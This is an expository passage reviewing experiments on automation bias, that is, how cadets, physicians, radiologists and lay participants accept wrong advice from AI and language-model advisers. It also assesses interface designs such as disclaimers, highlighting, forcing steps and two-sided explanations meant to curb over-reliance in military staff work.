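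The same problem may make the cadets' advantage look smaller than it is, because wrong advice can't mislead someone whose first answer was wrong. In the practice rounds, civilians were right 52% of the time and cadets 77%. If they did as well in the easy rounds, civilians abandoned a right answer in about 35% of the cases where wrong advice contradicted it (18.2/52), and cadets in about 11% (8.3/77). These are rough estimates, because the practice rounds had no time limit.

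### Why the cadets did better

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, against 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. For civilians the description made almost no difference (11.7% against 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their trust to a system's proven reliability. However, the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other, since the researchers had set the accuracy of both at random. The cadets responded sensibly to a claim they could not check, and a supplier could make the same claim in a brochure.

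The paper's descriptive tables put switching at 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, but its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. The rates in the text are about half those in the tables, so they may count only switches in one direction, such as towards wrong answers, but this is a guess. Civilians switched more often than cadets in both sets.

West Point training may explain the cadets' advantage, but so may several other differences between the groups. The task had two possible answers, so the civilians' 52% in practice was barely better than guessing, and many may not have understood the task or tried. The cadets were volunteers from a selective academy and earned a little course credit. The civilians answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues think the gap in time does little harm because the aircraft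 task doesn't depend on knowing about technology, but the gap could still have changed how people respond to an adviser described as AI.

The cadets still did better in the adjusted comparison, which accounts for some of these differences. None of the other factors, including practice scores and knowledge of AI, reliably predicted who would follow wrong advice. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to training, and they acknowledge they can't prove the training made the difference.

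Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), is therefore too strong. The article also describes the cadets as less likely to trust "a mistaken chatbot", but the adviser was not a chatbot. It only identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy, with a sentence on how well tested it was, and it gave no reasons or sources and held no conversation. The experiment can't show whether cadets would resist a fluent paragraph explaining why the aircraft was friendly.

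It also covers only advice that people could accept or reject, not mistakes that a system fails to flag. Cadets are not yet staff officers, and Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". He and his co-authors suggest repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and mid- or late-career officers.

### What knowing about AI changes

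The civilians came from a larger study of about 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, how much the person had heard about AI, and whether the person had programmed or used AI tools. They expected people who knew a little about AI to trust it most, because slight knowledge can make people overconfident.

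Their results seem to fit. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top. But the 16% comes from extending a fitted curve to a score of 1, and nobody in the study scored above about 0.9. At that score, the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people who knew nothing about AI.

Frequent switching may also reflect corrected mistakes rather than over-reliance, because the advice was right about half the time. Horowitz and Kahn provide better evidence from people who had done poorly during practice. About 50% of switches following AI advice corrected a mistake among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. Knowing about AI may have helped them choose when to follow the advice, although people who know more about AI probably differ in other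 ways too.

Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets' greater knowledge places them further along this curve, towards well-judged reliance. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the score, and the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42. If the two versions are comparable, the curve predicts that cadets would switch more than most people, but they switched less, so their advantage probably has another source.

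A randomised trial in Pakistan suggests that a course on AI is not enough protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In mid-2025 each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal references and, if they chose, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

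Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with the planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 20). These scores are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the whole loss came from those three, the wrong advice lowered the score by about 28 points in each.

The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped considerably even though the doctors remained vulnerable. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may come from good advice helping the other doctors. But the misled doctors were free not to use the model, and they knew that models make mistakes.

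An officer can't tell from a general warning about AI which answer is wrong. Even an officer who knows that models invent phase lines still has to check each one against the division's order.

### Experts who answered first

In the Pakistani trial, doctors could look at the model's advice before they had made up their own minds. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology first answered each question alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and gave their final answer. Twenty of them had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training.

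Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts show what happened in the four possible situations:

| Doctor's first answer | Model's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The doctors gave up a right answer they had already committed to in 17 of the 48 cases where the model's answer was wrong. The source passages seem to have mattered a great deal. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the passages supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

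This comparison isn't randomised and rests on 48 decisions. The doctors judged the passages after seeing the model's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because they had already begun to change their minds. Still, specialists can read a relevant passage on their own subject and draw the wrong conclusion from it. The daytime rule in the invented convoy example could mislead a transport officer in the same way.

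Experts can also do worse by ignoring a model. In the third-to-last row of the table, doctors who were wrong rejected the model's right answer in 61 of 171 cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors access to a language model alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors in that trial scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access left much of its help unused.

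### Years of experience

The clearest comparison between experience levels comes from radiology, though it involved an image-reading aid instead of a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists, who believed they were using a new AI product, rate 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

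| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With right suggestions, all three groups of radiologists did about equally well. With wrong ones, experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced group's accuracy fell by 37 points. In a headquarters, too, a new captain and a veteran planner may produce equally good work with a model until it makes a mistake.

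Research on language models also suggests that expertise protects people, but there is less of it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that more advanced training strongly protected radiology residents who judged written breast-cancer cases, with an odds ratio of 0.09 (1 would mean no effect). Only 20 residents took part, so the true effect could be much smaller.

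In these studies, the more experienced doctors had also done more of the task being tested. Military rank is different because promotion moves officers away from detailed work. A radiologist with 20 years' experience has probably read mammograms for most of that time, but a colonel with 20 years' service may have spent only two or three years calculating fuel needs. No experiment seems to have compared how officers of different ranks respond to wrong advice from a language model.

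Senior officers have long practice in judging the people who advise them. Perry (2026), an Air Force officer, draws on this practice in *Trust but Verify*, proposing that commanders treat language models as "junior lieutenants" and assess their character, competence and control, much as they assess subordinates. The comparison is a useful reminder to supervise the model, but it could mislead a commander about where to look for errors, because a model may explain a river crossing well and still put the bridge in the wrong place.

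Experience can also teach people when to leave a machine alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle, and a pilot who intervenes makes a crash more likely. Launches are much alike, and engineers can test the computer on them thousands of times. A military staff has no comparable test record for a model's forecast of what an enemy general will do.

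### Consultants and lawyers

Professionals outside medicine have also made mistakes in their own fields when using a language model. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's ability. Those who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it. Analysing such problems was their job, and most of the consultants without AI answered correctly, so the model seems to have led others away from an answer they could have reached themselves.

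That same year, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after a court filing cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT had about thirty years' experience. The case shows a limit of expertise, although one case can't show how common such mistakes are among lawyers. No lawyer remembers every decided case, so an unfamiliar name is no reason for suspicion. The experienced lawyer could have discovered the fabrication only by looking the cases up, which a newly qualified lawyer could have done just as well. An officer who reads "paragraph 4-41" must also look it up, unless he knows that the chapter ends at 4-30.

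### When an officer can catch the mistake

The dermatology results suggest a way to estimate how much protection expertise gives. Suppose an officer works out his own answer before he sees the model's. He resists the model's error if his own answer is right and he sticks to it, so

share of the model's errors resisted = k·r

where k is the chance that his answer is right when the model's is wrong, and r is the chance that he then keeps it. The model gave 92 wrong answers in Chanda and colleagues' study. The doctors had been right in 48 of these cases (k = 52%) and kept their answer in 31 (r = 65%), so they resisted 34% of the model's errors.

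The doctors had been right on 71% of all the questions, but on only 52% of those the model got wrong, probably because some questions are hard for everyone. An officer's general record in his field may likewise overstate how often he will be right when the model is wrong. His expertise helps most when the model makes a mistake that a trained person would not.

In the example of B Company's march, an infantry officer who takes the distance from the map and does the sum before reading the draft gets 0853, so the order's 0630 looks absurd. He has little reason to give way, because he knows how he got his own figure. If he reads 0630 first, he may never do the sum. To illustrate with invented figures, he might have k = 0.95 and r = 0.9 for march times, and so resist 86% of the model's errors. For the paragraph on electronic warfare, he might have k = 0.3 and r = 0.5, and resist only 15%. In a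 subject where he can't form any answer of his own, k is zero and he has to consult a source or a colleague.

It is less certain how much it matters whether the officer or the model answers first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors using AI outperformed those using conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. That result concerns overall performance, and an officer who reads the model's answer first could do equally well on average but catch fewer of its mistakes. None of the studies described here both planted errors and randomly varied which answer came first, so the claim that answering first protects officers remains a reasonable inference.

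Better evidence supports the need for expertise in the right field. The radiologists who had read the most mammograms were the best at resisting wrong suggestions, and in the experiments on irrelevant neuroscience, the experts were not impressed. In a headquarters, the supply officer is therefore the best person to catch a wrong fuel figure, and the intelligence officer the best person to question a claim about enemy tanks. The chief of staff, who reads all the estimates, may be an expert in only one of their subjects.

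## Output and interface designs against over-trust

A headquarters can change how it presents a model's answers to its chief of staff, who can't be an expert in every subject he reads about. Researchers have tried adding warnings, marking doubtful words, presenting arguments for both sides and making people think before they see the answer. In tests, none of which used military officers, most of these designs led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but several also led them to reject more right ones.

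In Ibrahim and colleagues' account, reliance depends on how likely people think the model is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right without it, and what they stand to gain or lose. A warning mainly makes the model seem less reliable, while asking people to answer first gives them something to compare with the model's answer.

### Doubting everything and spotting errors

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three designs on about 400 people in the United States. Participants answered two logic questions from the American law-school entrance test and guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

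One group saw a disclaimer asking them to verify the advice. Another saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A third saw an argument for an answer but had to work out the answer themselves. A control group saw the advice alone.

The researchers counted only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. These are the results for the logic questions:

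| What people saw | Accepted right advice (a) | Accepted wrong advice (b) | Raises accuracy if the advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | – |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | Any share of the time |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | Less than 56% of the time |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | Less than 70% of the time |

The last column is calculated with the accuracy formula in the first section. It makes highlighting and unstated answers look slightly better than they are, because the questions had five options and people who rejected wrong advice could still choose another wrong answer.

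Highlighting cut acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points, but it also cut acceptance of right advice by 14. If the advice is right 90% of the time, the change in accuracy is

0.9 × (−14) − 0.1 × (−18) ≈ −11 points

A design can in this way reduce over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance, as Bo and colleagues generally found. People became more doubtful of all the advice but not much better at picking out the bad part. The 14-point fall could be due to chance, though, so highlighting may do less harm than it appears to.

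In this calculation, p is the share of disagreements in which the model is right, and it depends on the reader. Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and an officer on 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 26 questions in every 100, and the model is right on 18 of those, or 69%. If the officer can only guess, the model is right in 90% of their disagreements. Designs that make officers doubt all advice equally therefore reduce accuracy most when officers are reading outside their own field.

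Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the share of right advice a person accepts divided by the share of wrong advice they accept. This ratio can mislead. Someone who accepts 20% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice scores 2, while someone who accepts 90% and 50% scores only 1.8 but does far better with a model that is usually right.

The disclaimer was the only design that produced a statistically significant improvement in this ratio, from 1.17 to 1.62, and only on the logic questions. The p-value was 0.04 and the researchers made 12 such comparisons, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

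### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was not a language model, suggested answers, a quarter of which were wrong.

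Some participants had to decide before they saw the suggestion and could then change their minds. Some waited 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
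| Chose the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing steps undid a little less than half of the harm from wrong suggestions, but overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so these averages imply that participants' accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this fall separately, and it could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing steps lower overall accuracy once the AI is right more than about 79% of the time.

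The three forcing steps did not differ reliably in their effect, but they would take a staff very different amounts of time. The wait lasts 30 seconds. An officer asked for his own march time has to measure the route and do the sum, which may take most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

Answering before seeing the advice also gives only partial protection. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, and the control group still switched to the wrong advice 56% of the time.

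People tend to dislike such steps. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. An officer who resents having to enter his own estimate can type any number to move on.

Leaving the answer unstated, as Bo and colleagues did, had a similar problem. In the jar task, participants had to do the last calculation themselves, and many seem to have kept their own guess instead. The share who moved their guess at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when the advice was good, and from 85% to 57% when it was bad. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first guess.

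Forcing steps are harder to apply to drafting. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) leaves open whether these steps work when people use AI text to create content. An officer can't write his own version of a 20-page annex before he opens the model's, but he could first write down the two or three most important figures and then compare them with the draft.

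### Marking the doubtful words

Highlighting is meant to direct a reader's limited time to the weakest part of an answer. It works only if the marked words are the ones most likely to be wrong. Bo and colleagues marked words by their probability, which also depends on how many ways there are to phrase something. If a model splits its probability between "road" and "route", the word it picks may be highlighted, while a wrong march time that it gave a high probability stays unmarked.

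Participants in the highlighting group spent longer on the advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, their confidence also rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly. Bo and colleagues suggest that training might help people use the highlights better.

Software can instead highlight the parts of the source text that most affected the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that separately highlighted words can't show how a model combined them. Suppose the software highlights "70 tonnes" in the vehicle list and "40 tonnes" in the engineers' report. The officer still has to realize that one is a tank's weight and the other a bridge's limit. Highlights that connect the two figures would make the conflict easier to see. Sun argues that no single form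 of explanation suits every task, and that researchers should test separately whether an explanation is faithful, understandable and useful.

### Arguments for and against

A two-sided explanation gives reasons to doubt an answer as well as reasons to accept it, which addresses the reader's failure to look for objections. In the study of false trust by Palod and colleagues, people who saw two-sided explanations accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones, while those who saw the answer alone accepted 61% and 53%. If both differences are real, two-sided explanations raise readers' accuracy however often the model is right, which makes them more promising than highlighting.

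The evidence is thin, however, because each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The rough 95% intervals are −8 to 20 points for the fall in accepted wrong answers and −6 to 20 points for the rise in accepted right ones. According to the abstract, only two-sided explanations genuinely improved people's judgement, but people who saw the model's full reasoning trace were just as accurate overall.

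Participants rated 72% of the two-sided explanations as helpful. They were right in 64% of those cases, and in 51% of the cases where they rated the explanation unhelpful. With traces, they were right less often when they rated the trace helpful than when they rated it unhelpful.

Two-sided explanations may help most when the reader knows something about the subject but not enough to be sure. Participants who thought they could solve a problem given time were right 64% of the time with two-sided explanations and 47% with the answer alone. Those who said they already knew the answer did worse with two-sided explanations (62%) than with the answer alone (80%). These subgroups are small, but a clever objection could plausibly lead an expert to abandon a sound judgement.

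A model asked for objections will write them even when the answer is right. If the model is right 95% of the time, 19 of every 20 contrary cases will argue against a right answer, and officers may learn to skip them. The experiment was too short to show whether this happens.

### Several answers to one question

Running a model several times on the same question can expose a mistake it doesn't make every time. If one answer puts B Company at the village by 0630 and another by 0853, the officer knows that at least one is wrong and has a reason to check the map.

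Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, gave 252 people one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. The researchers had asked participants for their own answer beforehand, so they could count how many switched:

| | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
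|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the passages disagreed, fewer people followed the majority, but the drop was about the same whether the majority was right or wrong, so disagreement did not make people better at choosing. The numbers are small. Participants were also answering comprehension questions, so some may have repeated what the passages stated without believing it.

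The researchers controlled when the passages disagreed. A real model's answers probably conflict more often on questions it gets wrong, so disagreement would be more useful in practice. A mistake the model repeats every time would still get through, as the 18 people who gave up a right answer show.

Lee and colleagues found that people understood the material better when two passages conflicted, but found no reliable gain with three. Reading more passages also takes longer. Software could compare several runs of the model and show an officer only the figures that differ, though nobody seems to have tested this on staff work.

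### Clarifying questions

A language model can ask clarifying questions before it answers an incomplete request. When an officer asks how long a move will take, the model can ask which route he means and whether the convoy will travel at night. These questions should prevent some wrong answers, but they may also make officers more likely to accept the wrong answers that remain.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday planning tasks, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the model's plan. Everyone saw one sound plan and two that each broke a stated requirement.

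| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a sound plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Participants who answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and relied on the assistant more, but did not rate it as more trustworthy. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have missed the increase in reliance. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because their plans matched their preferences, while the other group's plans followed preferences picked at random.

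The assistant's questions seem to have made participants treat some topics as settled. Participants accepted 60% of flawed plans when the flaw concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. In one example, a participant who wanted to install the lock himself got a plan that let him do so, but the lock would take two weeks to arrive. An officer who has just told a model that his convoy moves at night might likewise see the correct night speed and miss that the convoy arrives after division's deadline. Keeping the requirements on the screen beside the plan did not stop participants from accepting flawed plans.

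Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of flawed plans in advance, so their experiment doesn't measure the main benefit of clarifying questions, which is that they can prevent flawed plans. If people accept 52% of flawed answers when the model asks such questions, instead of 39%, the questions reduce the number of accepted errors only if they cut the error rate by more than a quarter. They might easily do that when a question about a march time is vague, but they can prevent few errors when the request already names the route, the hour and the vehicles.

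### General and specific warnings

The simplest design is a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under every answer. It takes almost no time to read, but people soon stop reading it. Participants in Bo and colleagues' study saw a disclaimer on only four questions, and the researchers warn that its effect may not last.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fuller warnings work better than that standard line. Of 500 American adults, some saw only the standard line, while the others first read a series of cards, each describing one risk of language models with an example from a health conversation. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks, while explaining how models work had no reliable extra effect.

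The cards did not make participants more confident about when to use a language model, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether participants accepted fewer wrong answers. Participants also had to spend at least five seconds on each card and rate its importance, and few officers would do that every morning.

Zheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a general warning may not be enough, because it can make an officer suspicious but he still has to find the error. Afterwards, the researchers pointed out each flaw and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People who had noticed the flaw accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected that something was wrong accepted it 90% of the time, compared with 92% for those who had noticed nothing. Participants may have misremembered what they noticed, but the gap is very large.

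A more specific warning would help a staff officer see what to check. "This tool got 6 of the last 40 march times wrong" gives an error rate for one kind of figure, and "none of the reports describes the far bank" identifies the missing fact. These experiments included neither kind of warning, and a staff could write the first only if it kept records of the tool's mistakes.

### A screen for a staff estimate

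Some of these designs could fit on one screen. Suppose a supply officer asks a model whether the brigade has enough fuel to move 120 trucks 80 km along ROUTE BLUE. The model estimates that the move will take 4,800 litres, and the brigade has 6,000.

| Part of the screen | What the officer sees | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | A box for his own rough figure, before the draft opens | Adopting the model's figure without thinking |
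| Facts linked to records | "120 trucks" opens today's vehicle list, and "80 km" opens the route on a map | Skipping a check because it takes too long |
| Assumptions listed apart | "The bridge stays open." "Each truck uses 0.5 litres per km." | Mistaking an assumption for a fact |
| Strongest contrary case | "If the bridge closes, the detour adds 60 km and the move needs 8,400 litres." | Stopping at the first good argument |
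| Origin tag | "Model draft. Truck count checked by Capt. Reed. Detour not checked." | Losing track of what people checked |

The contrary case is useful because it is specific. The officer can confirm the detour on a map, and he learns that the brigade would be 2,400 litres short.

The origin tag has to be part of the text, or it will be lost in copying like the geospatial agency's border. The software could add a short version, such as "(model draft, detour unchecked)", to every paragraph it exports. An officer could still delete it, but only deliberately. The tag should also record what someone checked, because the experiments on AI labels suggest that a tag mentioning only the model might make readers doubt sound work.

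Some parts of this screen have better evidence than others. Links to sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and forcing steps did the same in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. The evidence for including the contrary case comes mainly from Palod and colleagues' small groups. None of the experiments described here tested a separate list of assumptions or an origin tag that remains after export. Nobody seems to have tested any of the five parts with officers, or all five together with anyone.

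The parts could also interfere with one another, because a screen full of links and caveats may look already checked and lead readers to check less. The full screen takes time, so a staff might reserve it for figures that could stop an operation and use a plain draft for the rest.

Existing guidance supports some of this layout. Intelligence Community Directive 203 tells analysts to separate their information from their assumptions and judgements, and to consider alternatives. The geospatial agency's "machine-generated" border is the closest official example of an origin tag. Public accounts of GenAI.mil and VICTOR describe search, uploaded files and answers drawn from sources, but none seems to mention a first-judgement box, a contrary case or an origin tag that remains after export.

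A fair test would give officers old estimates with planted errors, with half the officers using this screen and half reading plain drafts. Detecting a fall in the share of errors accepted from 40% to 30% would take about 350 judgements of wrong figures for each version. With four errors per estimate, that means roughly 90 officers per version, and more if some officers consistently miss errors. Researchers should also record how many correct figures officers reject and how long they take, since a plain draft with an extra ten minutes for checking might work just as well.
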